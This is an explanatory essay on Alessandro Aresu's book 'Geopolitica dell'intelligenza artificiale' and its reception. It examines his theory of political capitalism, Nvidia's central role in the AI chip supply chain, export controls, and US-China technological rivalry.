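# Alessandro Aresu's "Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale" (2024): arguments and reception

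## What kind of book is it, and who wrote it?

*Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence") is a 576-page book by the Italian analyst Alessandro Aresu about the companies, factories, people and governments behind artificial intelligence. The Milanese publisher Feltrinelli released it in 2024, and it exists only in Italian. Aresu describes who designs and manufactures the chips for AI, where the industry's money comes from, and which sales Washington and Beijing permit. He tells much of the story through biographies, above all that of Jensen Huang, co-founder and chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia.

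A few terms from that industry need defining. A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first made GPUs for video games, and AI companies now use them to train and run their models. A foundry makes chips to other firms' designs, and the leading one is TSMC of Taiwan. A data centre is a building full of networked computers, with the power and cooling they need. Export controls are government restrictions on selling certain goods abroad, such as advanced chips and the machines that make them.

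The book came out two years after ChatGPT set off a wave of attention to AI in November 2022, when bookshops already had plenty of quick introductions to the subject. Testoni (2024), reviewing it for a librarians' journal, distinguishes it from these and describes it as a long essay with extensive notes and detours through Machiavelli, Musil, Leopardi, Keynes and Tolkien. How Aresu came to the subject helps explain this mixture.

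### A philosopher among supply chains

Aresu comes from Cagliari, in Sardinia, and trained in the philosophy of law. *Alessandro Aresu*, an interview in L'Unione Sarda about his previous book, lists his teachers as Guido Rossi, Massimo Cacciari and Enzo Bianchi. Of the three, Cacciari, a philosopher, most clearly influenced the AI book. Aresu dedicated it to him and called him "my teacher" in *Geopolitica dell'Intelligenza artificiale* (Reda, 2024), a long interview that is also the best guide to Aresu's aims for the book. Aresu's debut was a text on the philosophy of navigation, according to *Aresu* (Perulli, 2024), a review in the online magazine doppiozero.

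While still a philosophy student, Aresu met Lucio Caracciolo, who directs the Italian geopolitics magazine *Limes*, and he became the magazine's scientific adviser. An undated profile, Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Politico Advisor*, describes more than ten years of service to the Italian state, including as a board member of the Italian Space Agency, counsellor to Prime Minister Mario Draghi, and chief of policy staff at the Ministry of University and Research. The newitalianbooks book page, *Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), also lists the economy and foreign ministries among the bodies he has advised. Falasca (2024), in *Geopolitics of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that he consulted for Giorgia Meloni's government, which followed Draghi's.

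Aresu came to technology through law. His *Limes* article *Geopolitica della protezione* took up the argument of a 2018 book on foreign investment and national security that he wrote with M. Negro. The book discussed at length the rules of CFIUS, the American committee that examines foreign investments for security risks. Studying how takeovers are vetted leads easily to studying the companies themselves, and then their suppliers. Aresu told L'Unione Sarda that supply chains were "a natural evolution" of his research, and that "if you don't study these things, you make abstract discourses."

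### What Aresu means by political capitalism

*Geopolitica dell'intelligenza artificiale* is the third book in a series, after *Le potenze del capitalismo politico* ("The Powers of Political Capitalism", 2020) and *Il dominio del XXI secolo* ("The Dominion of the Twenty-First Century", 2022). All three rely on the same borrowed concept.

Aresu borrows the term "political capitalism" from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, Weber used "political" or "politically oriented" capitalism to describe ancient systems in which political power and economic needs were tightly bound together (Aresu, de Catheu and Gressani, *Capitalismes politiques en guerre*, 2023). He saw modern capitalism as a break with those systems, based on a new kind of rationality, but even to him the break did not look permanent. Aresu pointed out to Reda that Weber, like the economists Werner Sombart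 and Joseph Schumpeter, saw capitalism run up against large organisations and bureaucracy in the twentieth century, and that all three were unsure whether the result should still be called capitalism.

Aresu uses "political capitalism", Weber's label for the ancient world, to describe a present-day economy in which national security increasingly shapes markets and firms. He explained his reasoning to Reda. Because competition between the United States and China was growing, and new technologies were becoming more important to both wealth and power, he expected governments to stretch the idea of "national security" over more and more of economic life, until it became the distinctive political feature of the age, one that "devours" politics.

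National security can extend to so many transactions partly because advanced technology rarely has a purely civilian use. In L'Unione Sarda, Aresu gave the example of the aeroplane, a beautiful object that can also kill, and he extended the point to drones, algorithms and operating systems. The other reason is that making a smartphone or a car involves hundreds or thousands of companies, many of them abroad. If almost any component might matter to an army and might come from a rival's territory, very few transactions are safely outside the remit of security officials.

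What officials can do about it depends on legal tools, and Aresu concentrates on four.

- **Sanctions** cut a country or a firm off from trade. After the sanctions on Russia, according to Perulli (2023), in *Cina-Usa*, a review of the 2022 book, worldwide semiconductor exports to Russia fell by 90%.
- **Investment screening** lets a government stop a foreign buyer. Washington blocked the Chinese fund Wise Road Capital from taking over Magnachip, a South Korean chipmaker, so the buyer and the target were both foreign.
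- **Export controls** act on the seller. Once the United States put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its "entity list", suppliers needed a licence to export to it. Under American pressure the Dutch firm ASML also withheld the machines for making the most advanced chips from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.
- **Industrial policy** builds capacity at home, usually with public money, as with the American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.

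Such measures are not new, and Aresu and colleagues do not claim they are. Britain restricted the movement of technology and skilled labour in the nineteenth century to protect its lead, and during the Cold War the Western powers ran a joint committee, CoCom, to control exports to the Soviet bloc. Aresu and colleagues compare the present with the years between the Soviet collapse and the mid-2010s, when Western elites expected trade to moderate China and Russia and treated technology as a public good for all humanity. Against the longer record, political capitalism looks more like a return to old practices than a new system. Aresu's case for its novelty has to rest on the fact that states are now applying these tools inside supply chains that tie rivals together.

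The concept also applies to both China and the United States. In Perulli's reading of the 2022 book, each is a political capitalism, China directed by the Communist Party and the United States by its military-industrial apparatus. Applying the same concept to both is less useful for distinguishing the two systems than for understanding how Washington behaves, since the usual description of America as a market economy leaves CFIUS and the entity list as odd exceptions.

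Each of the three books has a narrower focus than the last. The first sets out the idea, with long passages on American antitrust law and Europe's hopes of technological independence. The second covers semiconductors and centres on TSMC. The third starts from the same chip supply chain and, Aresu told Reda, uses it to explain the business history of AI, "where the central company is Nvidia". Across the series, Aresu studies eleven technology firms in particular, including ASML, Huawei, the Chinese carmaker BYD, and the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

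### From Bacon to 2030

According to Perulli, Aresu begins the story of artificial intelligence with Leibniz, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted to reduce complicated reasoning to simple calculations so that machines could do the tedious work. Leibniz also suits a book about geopolitics because he followed the reports of Jesuit missionaries and thought relations with China were Europe's greatest opportunity in his day. Aresu then turns to the twentieth-century founders Alan Turing, John von Neumann and Claude Shannon, who supplied the mathematics. Falasca describes how Aresu ties their work to the Cold War, microelectronics and the internet.

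Much of the rest of the book covers the history of the industry, including the rise of Nvidia, the London laboratory DeepMind, which Google later bought, and some of the lesser-known managers at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The page references in Testoni's review, which follow the 612-page digital edition, roughly show the order. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted that machines would overtake human intelligence, appears around page 130. The investor Peter Thiel appears on page 174, and the transformer, the 2017 technique behind today's language models, on page 206. A remark on European regulation by Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, is on page 370. Marc Andreessen and Palmer Luckey, two more technology investors and entrepreneurs, appear around pages 393 and 400. The contest between the United States and China is a theme throughout the book.

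Aresu returns to philosophy at the end of the book, with a letter from Alexandre Kojève to Leo Strauss about human beings who have become contented automata. A "minimal chronology" follows. It runs from 1624, when Francis Bacon wrote *New Atlantis*, his fable of an island devoted to research, to 2030, when, according to market forecasts, the semiconductor industry will reach $1 trillion in revenue.

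The philosophy helps explain the industry, at least in places. Perulli opens his review with a passage in which Aresu describes the foundry business in terms that recall Hegel's dialectic of master and servant: "The lord of the machines is the servant." TSMC sells no designs of its own and does exactly what its customers ask, with the greatest precision and no errors. It serves its customers so well that they all come to depend on it, which is why a contract manufacturer holds so much power.

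### Industrial history through lives

Huang's life connects the industrial chapters. In *Jensenmania*, an article from July 2024, before reviews of the book began to appear, Aresu (2024) recalls that he first took serious notice of Huang while writing the 2022 volume. He was watching a three-hour video from the thirtieth anniversary of the foundry TSMC in 2017, in which its founder, Morris Chang, questioned a panel of the heads of his largest customers and suppliers, including Huang, about the future of computing.

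Huang comes from Taiwan, the son of a schoolteacher and an engineer. VareseNews (2024) reports that he finished school at sixteen, two years early, earned a degree in electrical engineering at Oregon State University in 1984 and later a master's at Stanford, and worked at the chipmaker AMD. In 1993, aged thirty, he founded Nvidia with Chris Malachowsky and Curtis Priem, two engineers with experience at Sun and IBM. The company made graphics chips for games. Falasca describes how Aresu uses Huang's story to trace the spread of parallel computing from gaming to self-driving cars and computational biology.

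Nvidia's patience makes the story more than a success fable. In 2024 Aresu told Reda that the company would take in 100 billion dollars that year from data centres, a business that had not existed fifteen years earlier, though Nvidia was already investing in it then. In *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025), the transcript of an event at the Washington think tank CSIS, Huang described the wait as an advantage, saying that for a long time nobody paid him any attention, which gave him years to build up software, applications and relationships.

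Aresu also tells the story of Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford scientist who started the image archive ImageNet. She grew up in Chengdu and moved to Parsippany, New Jersey, at fifteen, with little English. Robert Sabella, a mathematics teacher at her high school, spent hours working with her, encouraged her to apply to Princeton, and later lent her money so that her family could open a laundry. In 2012, a year after Sabella died of cancer, a neural network called AlexNet won the recognition contest built on her archive, one of the events that led to the current AI boom. In *Fei-Fei Li. IA*, Aresu (2024) explained that while researching the book he decided to read every issue of the science-fiction fanzine that Sabella had written for a handful of readers. In it he found Sabella's doubts about his career, an account of Li's wedding on Capri, and a sarcastic column in praise of closing America's borders.

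Shane Legg, a dyslexic New Zealander, co-founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Before that, as Perulli retells it from the book, he met the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, Switzerland. Schmidhuber was a pioneer of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. IDSIA owed its existence to Angelo Dalle Molle, the Venetian businessman who had invented Cynar, an artichoke liqueur.

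Biographies like these are good evidence for some of Aresu's claims, including how much the American industry depends on migration. Nvidia and AMD, the two leading American designers of AI chips, both have chief executives from Taiwan, Huang and Lisa Su, who are also relatives. In *Gli Stati Uniti e la geopolitica nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*, a preface he wrote that spring for the Italian edition of an American book on AI, Aresu (2024) argued that America's technological strength still depends on its being the world's main destination for talent, and that Chinese researchers too had moved there for better prospects. The biographies give concrete examples of that dependence and include people such as Sabella, whom visa statistics would not record. They don't show how large the flow of migrants is, or how many equally gifted immigrants had no one like Sabella.

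A history built around founders also favours people whose bets paid off. Nvidia's long investment in data centres looks like foresight because the market arrived. Such a history leaves out companies that waited just as patiently for markets that never came, so the reader cannot judge how much was skill. Founders' stories also get embellished. VareseNews reports that Huang was waiting tables when he founded Nvidia, but by then he was an experienced chip engineer. He did work in a restaurant, but that was his first job, washing dishes at a Denny's, as the host recalled at the CSIS event.

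Because Aresu follows founders, workers appear in the book mostly as their employees. Perulli observes that Chang and Huang come across as heroes of capitalism who want no unions in their way, though Aresu told Reda that digital life would not exist without the hundreds of thousands or millions of workers at Foxconn, the electronics assembler, and similar companies. Aresu built his next book, *La Cina ha vinto* ("China Has Won", 2025), around the life of the Chinese political theorist Wang Huning and dedicated it to China's researchers and workers. Perulli (2025), in *La Cina ha vinto?*, found that it also neglects labor, with no trace of the workers who assemble smartphones in Shenzhen.

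Telling the story through people's careers also fits poorly with the book's theory. If national security now shapes the economy, the decisive figures include the officials who draft licence requirements and decide which companies go on a restricted list, but their careers make much weaker stories than Huang's.

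## Why does Aresu put chips and data centres ahead of algorithms?

Huang has such a large part in the book because Aresu thinks AI depends heavily on hardware. When Reda asked him what the public most misunderstands about AI, he said that people underestimate its physical side, above all computing power, the processing capacity that companies need to train and run their models. He thinks people picture groups working magic in San Francisco offices when they should picture factories, cooling systems, copper and steel.

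### Old ideas and new machines

Aresu begins his argument with a list of what AI needs: algorithms, data, researchers, capital, computing infrastructure and data centres. An algorithm here is the procedure by which a model learns from examples. Aresu had used a shorter list that spring in his preface to *Il nuovo fuoco* ("The New Fire"), the Italian edition of a book by the Georgetown scholars Ben Buchanan and Andrew Imbrie. They name three "sparks" (data, algorithms and computing power), and he found their answer convincing. He later added people, money and buildings, which a government can attract, tax or keep out. Algorithms are harder to stop at a border because researchers publish many of them.

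Aresu attributes AI's break with the past partly to data and largely to computing infrastructure. He told Reda that the main techniques are about forty years old, though he allows for later inventions such as the transformer. John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work, much of it done in the 1980s, on neural networks, which are programs made of simple connected units that adjust their connections in response to examples.

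Companies keep adding computing power because of the scaling law, the observation that models improve predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Aresu describes it as an investment hypothesis. That seems right, because the law summarises past results and the companies are betting that it will continue to hold. As long as they make that bet, Nvidia is central to the industry because it supplies most of the computing power.

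Aresu concedes that this thesis also serves Nvidia's interests, but he defends it as an account of what happened and adds that "for now, Nvidia is right."

Aresu's argument is weak in ranking hardware and algorithms at all. Testoni, drawing on the book, explains that earlier language programs processed a sentence word by word, whereas a transformer processes the whole sentence at once. GPUs are good at this kind of parallel work. Nvidia had been selling powerful GPUs for years before 2017, when a new algorithm made them far more useful for language. Older ideas did need this hardware, but its usefulness for language also depended on a new idea. Aresu's ordering therefore explains who holds power in the industry more convincingly than it explains why the models work.

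### The factories behind a prompt

Testoni recommends the book to librarians partly because it makes readers aware of the supply chains behind a ChatGPT prompt.

When someone types a question, software turns the words into numbers and passes them to the model, which consists of billions of numbers called parameters. The model calculates a likely next fragment of text, adds it to the answer and starts again. Each fragment takes so many multiplications that a phone or laptop cannot run the largest models, so the question goes to a data centre.

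Aresu told Reda that most data-centre jobs come during construction and that very few remain once the centre is running. The centre needs electricity for its processors and often water to cool them, and he compared bringing in the water to quenching the machines' thirst.

The data centres contain Nvidia's systems. A large model does not fit on one GPU, so many GPUs share the work and exchange results over very fast connections. Nvidia designs the GPUs, but TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each GPU also needs high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep it busy. Almost all of this memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, according to *Meno chip, più cervello. La lezione di DeepSeek all'Europa* (Fukogama, 2026), which otherwise argues against the industry's heavy demand for hardware.

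TSMC in turn depends on ASML, whose machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Aresu has called ASML a de facto monopoly, although he notes that a growing number of start-ups want to challenge it. The supply chain also depends on suppliers of industrial gases and chemicals, and beyond them on steel, copper and energy. Taiwanese companies assemble the finished parts into servers.

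In *Geopolitics of artificial intelligence* (2025), an interview with the trade magazine Making Pharma Industry, Aresu built on Nvidia's description of data centres as factories of AI, saying that they depend on "factories of the factories of artificial intelligence". He called the control and organisation of this chain the most critical issue in the contest, and far more complex than anything software companies face.

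The chain also limits how fast anyone can grow, however much money they have. TSMC has said it cannot fill all its orders, and SK Hynix has reported a shortage of memory chips, according to Startmag's *Where the success of South Korea in memory chips comes from*. Nvidia has responded by promising its suppliers more money in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's summary of its November filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

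### From graphics cards to whole systems

Nvidia came to AI from video games because the two need similar arithmetic. A game has to calculate the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and a graphics chip can calculate most of them at the same time. Neural networks also require huge numbers of multiplications that can run in parallel. Testoni reports that many developers of the early graphics technology were gamers, and that cryptocurrency brought Nvidia another burst of demand before AI did.

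The change took a decade. Aresu traces the data-centre business back to 2014, when Nvidia was already pointing to higher revenue from supercomputers and data centres. He also recalls that at TSMC's anniversary event in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, Huang explained how quickly the deep learning market was growing and would keep growing.

Aresu told Reda that by 2024 Nvidia no longer made "chips" but "systems", and acted as a kind of head of the supply chain. The book's portrait of Eyal Waldman, which Perulli mentions, helps explain how. Waldman is the Israeli founder of the networking company Mellanox, which Nvidia bought in 2020 for its technology, which links thousands of processors so that they work like one machine. Nvidia (2025) now describes itself as a "full-stack computing infrastructure company", meaning that it supplies the hardware and the layers of software above it. Its newest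 product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, is a full rack with 72 GPUs. In November 2026 it announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face, the website where developers share open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Selling systems helps Nvidia keep customers who could design their own chips. Google is the best test, since it has made its own AI processors, called TPUs, for about a decade. These have reduced Google's purchases from Nvidia but never ended them. Nvidia kept its lead, although Aresu remarks in his preface that readers of Buchanan and Imbrie might have expected Google's huge investment to end it. He credits the dependence of Nvidia's main customers and Nvidia's success in becoming a platform that other companies build on.

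Google keeps buying Nvidia's chips because it rents computing power to other businesses, and many of their engineers have written their software for Nvidia's tools. Nvidia counts six million developers. If Google offered only its own TPUs, some of those customers would have to rewrite their programs or rent from someone else. Startmag reported that Google presented new TPUs for training and running language models in 2026, in order to depend less on Nvidia. Google Cloud is also among the first companies to receive Nvidia's Vera Rubin system. Meta is developing its own chip, also to reduce its dependence on Nvidia. A company that designs its own chips avoids Nvidia's prices, but it still has to find a factory and buy memory, often from Nvidia's suppliers.

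### Who can afford the machines?

Aresu attributes the industry's concentration to the cost of chips and data centres. He told Reda that infrastructure takes more capital as it becomes more powerful, so the business moves towards the companies that have the most. A company that can pay for more computing power can train a better model, which brings in customers and investors, whose money buys more computing power. Venture capital, which financed earlier generations of Silicon Valley companies, is often no longer enough. Aresu sees an American oligopoly of competing giants and a smaller Chinese one.

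Aresu's main examples were Google, with DeepMind, and Microsoft, which he called the substantial owner of OpenAI, with 49% of the shares and control of the infrastructure OpenAI needed to operate. The Microsoft example is now out of date. A reorganisation of OpenAI in October 2025 left Microsoft with about 27%, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on supplying OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI had already joined SoftBank, Oracle and the investment fund MGX in Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI infrastructure over four years. It later raised $122 billion at a valuation above $800 billion, partly from individual investors, according to Startmag. OpenAI depends less on Microsoft than it did in 2024 but needs even more money, as one would expect from Aresu's argument.

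Much of Nvidia's data-centre revenue also comes from outside a small group of giant buyers. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of that revenue, according to secwatch.observer. The remaining $47.5 billion came from specialised AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses, whose purchases had nearly tripled in a year. The figures imply that sales to the largest cloud and internet companies grew by only about 70%.

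Nvidia has itself invested in some of these newer buyers, however. CoreWeave buys Nvidia's GPUs, installs them in its data centres and rents out the computing power. Nvidia owns about 12% of CoreWeave, according to Il Post's *Un problema per Nvidia è un problema per l'AI* (2026), and has invested an estimated $99 billion in AI companies altogether. One investment in CoreWeave, of $2 billion, was meant to speed up the construction of more than five gigawatts of capacity, Simonetta reported in *Nvidia bets on cloud and invests 2 billion in CoreWeave*. Nvidia has also formed partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR that aim to raise $500 billion for AI data centres, according to Aliperto's *AI factory, Nvidia si allea coi fondi per mobilitare 500 miliardi* (2026). More companies can now afford the machines than Aresu's account suggests, but quite a few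 of them can do so because Nvidia helps with the financing.

Aresu regards American antitrust policy as one of the two truly political questions in this industry, the other being the relation between capital and labour. He told Reda that he has long found Lina Khan's ideas important. Under Biden, Khan chaired the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law. She belongs to the neo-Brandeisian school, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, which holds that regulators should worry about concentrated private power itself as well as high consumer prices. An official who looked only at prices might see little wrong with a market in which AI keeps getting cheaper, but a neo-Brandeisian would ask why the dominant supplier owns shares in its customers.

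### Cheaper models and rising spending

Aresu's best evidence in 2024 was the $100 billion that he expected Nvidia to earn from data centres that year. The figure was plausible, since the company's total revenue for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 was $130.5 billion, games included. Nvidia has since exceeded it in a single quarter, reporting data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion in November 2026, 110% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in about 93% of the company's revenue that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, even assuming it sells no data-centre processors to China.

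Revenue on this scale shows that Nvidia's customers believe in computing power, but it doesn't prove them right. Il Post points out that AI companies' income does not yet cover their spending, so investors are paying for many of the chips in the hope of later profits. Nvidia's investments in its customers also inflate demand, but they cannot explain most of it, because even if the whole $99 billion had come back as orders, it would have been less than Nvidia's data-centre sales for a single quarter. The industry's reliance on one supplier is itself a danger. When Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12, 2026, Il Post warned that uncertainty about Nvidia could change how investors value AI companies in general, which could then hurt Nvidia.

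Aresu told Making Pharma Industry that data centres could not keep growing at the same rate indefinitely, and that companies would turn more to robotics and biotechnology. He does not think a crash would refute his argument, and reminded Reda that the United States kept its technological power after the dot-com bubble burst.

Efficiency is a more serious challenge to his argument. Fukogama presents the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that good software can outdo greater computing power. American restrictions kept DeepSeek from buying Nvidia's most advanced chips, so its engineers used a design that needs much less calculation for each answer. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of a model into specialised parts and activates only a few of them for each piece of text. By DeepSeek's own figures, one training run cost about $6 million, compared with an estimated $100 million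 for OpenAI's GPT-4, which performed about as well.

The comparison overstates DeepSeek's achievement. The $6 million covers the computing for one run, and Fukogama also cites an estimate of around $1 billion for the company's total investment, more than 150 times as much. OpenAI had also released GPT-4 back in March 2023, so DeepSeek showed how cheaply a skilled team could match an older model.

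Nvidia's customers could have used such savings to match older models for less money, but they doubled their spending on its data-centre products instead. Some of the extra capacity serves new users and longer tasks, which became affordable because prices fell. The rest goes into trying to build better models than any that exist, which costs far more than matching an old one. Aresu's thesis holds up well for companies that want to lead, but it is weaker for those content to follow a year or so behind, because they need far fewer chips than the leaders did. Even these followers may need human expertise as well. Fukogama cites the laboratory AISLE, which argued that small, free models could find the same software flaws as Claude Mythos, a very large model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, but only with a human expert directing the search.

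DeepSeek's savings also suggest that Aresu underestimates algorithms. Testoni summarises Moore's law, the chip industry's rule of thumb, as a doubling of processor power every two years. At that pace, better hardware would have roughly halved the cost of a training run between the release of GPT-4 and that of DeepSeek's model, less than two years later. By Fukogama's figures, the cost fell by more than 90%. DeepSeek did this without Nvidia's best chips, so much of the saving probably came from better models and software. But the companies making those improvements still test their ideas on large numbers of GPUs, and many of the cheap models were trained on the output of expensive ones.

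## Who has power and who depends on whom, in Aresu's account?

When only one or two companies can supply an essential part, any government that can give those companies orders has power over everyone who needs that part. Aresu calls the study of such positions the geopolitics of technology. In an interview with the newspaper Giornale di Brescia (Martinelli 2026, *Aresu: «La competizione tecnologica tra Stati Uniti e Cina è strutturale»*), he defined it as how people, companies and capital are spread around the world and how they relate to their governments. He compares the United States and China on nearly the same factors, but adds factories.

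### Talent, capital and industry

In Aresu's view, America attracts people and money, while China trains more people and manufactures more. Besides Huang and Su, he pointed Reda to the Indian-born heads of Alphabet and Microsoft, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella. China produces the most scientists and engineers, and he thinks its universities have improved.

Many of the people China trains go on to study or work in America, so the United States depends on its main rival for part of its advantage. Lara Translate's *China has won*, an automatic summary of a lecture by Aresu, reports 277,000 Chinese students at American universities in the latest academic year, behind 330,000 Indians. Aresu asked Reda whether American technological power would suffer if tension with Beijing reduced this flow, and left the question open. In his preface from the same year, he listed several things that could reduce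 the flow, including a more closed China, American resistance to immigration, and the ambitions of India and Vietnam.

Some figures support his comparison. Making Pharma Industry introduced its 2025 interview with Aresu by citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. China produced more than 23% of the world's AI publications in 2023 and the United States 9.2%. In 2024, however, American organisations released 40 models that the index classed as notable, against 15 from China, and private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The United States thus had almost twelve times the investment but fewer than three times as many notable models. Chinese developers may get more out of their money, but the investment figures leave out state funding and much of what large companies spend from their own budgets.

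On industry, Aresu borrows the economist Richard Baldwin's description of China as the world's manufacturing superpower. According to the lecture summary, China's manufacturing output by value added was half that of the United States when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, and is now double. Aresu's favourite example of a Chinese company is BYD, which he told Reda had nearly a million employees, more than 110,000 of them in research and development. Volkswagen assumed that Chinese drivers would keep buying its cars as their market grew, but they bought from Chinese companies instead. Aresu thinks any sensible person could have foreseen this.

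It is less clear how much a million car workers help with AI. Aresu told Making Pharma Industry that industrial capacity "still matters, even in this field", and it clearly does for servers, power equipment and robots. But the scarcest parts of the chain are advanced processors, their memory and the machines that print the chips, and the leading producers of all three are outside China.

### Why this is not another Cold War

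China's factories are also Aresu's reason for rejecting the Cold War comparison. He told Reda that the Soviet Union was never a manufacturing superpower and that the West could do without its goods. China is essential to the world market as both a producer and a customer, so a slowdown or a property crisis there hurts companies everywhere. Perulli mentions some of the business ties the 2024 book describes. Mobileye, the Israeli driving-technology company that Intel bought, works with the Chinese carmaker FAW, and Nvidia works with Xpeng and BYD.

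Aresu's preface makes the present rivalry look harder to manage than the Cold War. Mutually assured destruction gave its two sides a more or less stable basis for agreements. AI has no obvious equivalent, partly because the line between civilian and military uses keeps moving and partly because private companies have so much of the money and talent.

Others describe the book in more Cold War terms than Aresu himself uses. Falasca writes of a "technological cold war" and newitalianbooks of a "technological war". In the Brescia interview, Aresu said that one of two factions in Washington holds the Cold War view and sees China as another Soviet Union. The other wants more cooperation, out of personal interest and because the US and Chinese economies depend on each other. He expects the two factions to keep fighting each other no matter who is president, and doubts that relations between Donald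 Trump and Xi Jinping will change much.

### What export controls have done

The history of American chip controls fits that picture of two factions. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require licences for exports to China of chips above certain performance limits and of the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with slower versions that fell just below the limits, which Washington tightened a year later. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China under the tighter rules. That summer it let sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200 for 25%. Meanwhile, Chinese officials were discouraging the country's companies from buying Nvidia's products.

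Aresu told Making Pharma Industry in 2025 that American policy was "a series of bold moves, often later revised or adjusted". He thought Washington could bring some production home and, with difficulty, push some supply chains to exclude China, but he considered a complete reindustrialisation of the United States unlikely. Vietnam, Malaysia, Mexico and India stood to gain from the rerouting of supply chains.

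The revenue-sharing deals fit poorly with his theory of political capitalism. If national security came before everything else, a government would not grant licences in exchange for a share of revenue. The deals fit better with a looser version of the theory, in which governments intervene in trade more and more and use security as the legal ground, whatever their motive at the time. By November 2026 Nvidia had stopped counting on the Chinese market anyway.

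China's chipmakers have to work without ASML's most advanced machines. SMIC can print fine patterns on older equipment by exposing the silicon several times, but this takes longer and spoils more chips. It used this method to make a 7-nanometre processor for a Huawei phone in 2023, though Washington had hoped to keep it from producing chips of that generation. Aresu told Giornale di Brescia that he expects the United States to keep pressing the Netherlands to withhold ASML's machines from China, even those much less advanced than its best. Such pressure makes sense only if American officials think the older machines are helping China to catch up.

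Some American companies, in turn, now depend on Chinese AI models. On November 20, 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise. Their examples, according to the news site The Record, were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

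However, Beijing has less leverage over Airbnb through a model than Washington has over a Chinese laboratory through Nvidia. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides, although it may have to do without the next version. A laboratory that cannot buy more chips is limited to the computing power it has or can find elsewhere. The report is still a problem for an account that puts hardware first, because Chinese developers won these American users with software while their own access to chips was restricted.

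### Does Aresu think China has won?

In 2025, Aresu told Making Pharma Industry that it was "hard to imagine one side gaining any kind of definitive leadership". The title of his book *La Cina ha vinto* ("China has won"), published the same year, seems to contradict him, but it is unclear whose opinion the title expresses because he tells the book from someone else's point of view.

Wang Huning spent six months in the United States in 1988 as a young politics professor. He visited dozens of cities and universities, took notes on companies, consumers and homeless people, and published *America Against America* in 1991. He later left the university for the Communist Party leadership and has advised three successive leaders. Aresu, as Perulli describes it, imagines himself in Wang's place and retells Wang's book in a form closer to a novel than an essay.

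The title came from Michael Froman, a former US trade representative who now heads the Council on Foreign Relations. He published an essay in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 and summarised it in CFR's *How China Won*. He argued that the United States had spent decades trying to make China's economy more like its own, and had ended up copying China's protectionism, subsidies and limits on investment. He concluded that, in the struggle over who sets the rules of international competition, "this round is over. And China won." He left open whether the United States could play by those rules as well as China does, and his summary does not mention AI.

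Reviewers have taken the title more literally. Giuntini (2026), in *La Cina ha vinto*, presents it as Aresu's own thesis that China has already prevailed in technology and industry by holding key positions in the digital revolution and advanced manufacturing. Perulli calls it a borrowed slogan but thinks the book provides a lot of evidence for it. Yet Giuntini also reports that Aresu discusses China's debt, ageing population, social tensions and remaining technological dependence, and wonders whether Chinese researchers will want to live in China or in America. According to the lecture summary, Aresu called the victory partial and perhaps temporary, and pointed out that India has a younger and now larger population.

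Aresu probably accepts Froman's verdict on manufacturing and the rules of trade, and uses Wang to show how the result looks from Beijing. The evidence for this reading is second-hand, but the reading fits what he said before and after the book. In November 2026 he called the technological competition "structural", and said he had followed it since Made in China 2025, the industrial plan that Beijing announced in 2015. He is unlikely to have described the competition that way if he thought one side had already won.

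Perulli's main complaint, that the book gives no account of Chinese society, also applies to the comparison by talent and industry. He points to the migrant workers without urban residence rights, whom he puts at 300 million, and the estimated 20% of young people without jobs. He also describes an exhausting competition in which pupils cram and companies undercut one another. Aresu's measures count training many engineers and high output as strengths. Perulli is right that the drawbacks also need examining, because a country can train the most engineers in the world and still fail to employ many of its graduates, and high output can go with very thin profits.

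### Taiwan and the Gulf

Aresu calls Taiwan the world capital of some parts of the chip industry and of electronics assembly, and told Giornale di Brescia that it is "for now" indispensable to everyone. He expects the AI boom to bring it 10% growth, but thinks its importance will shrink in the long run for demographic reasons. He did not say who would take over, which isn't obvious because South Korea and China are ageing too.

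Taiwan's customers would suffer badly from a war because they cannot do without it, but this does not guarantee that they would fight in one. Perulli complains that the six pages on Taiwan in *La Cina ha vinto* recount an old war of words between Chinese and Taiwanese universities while preparations for a real war go on.

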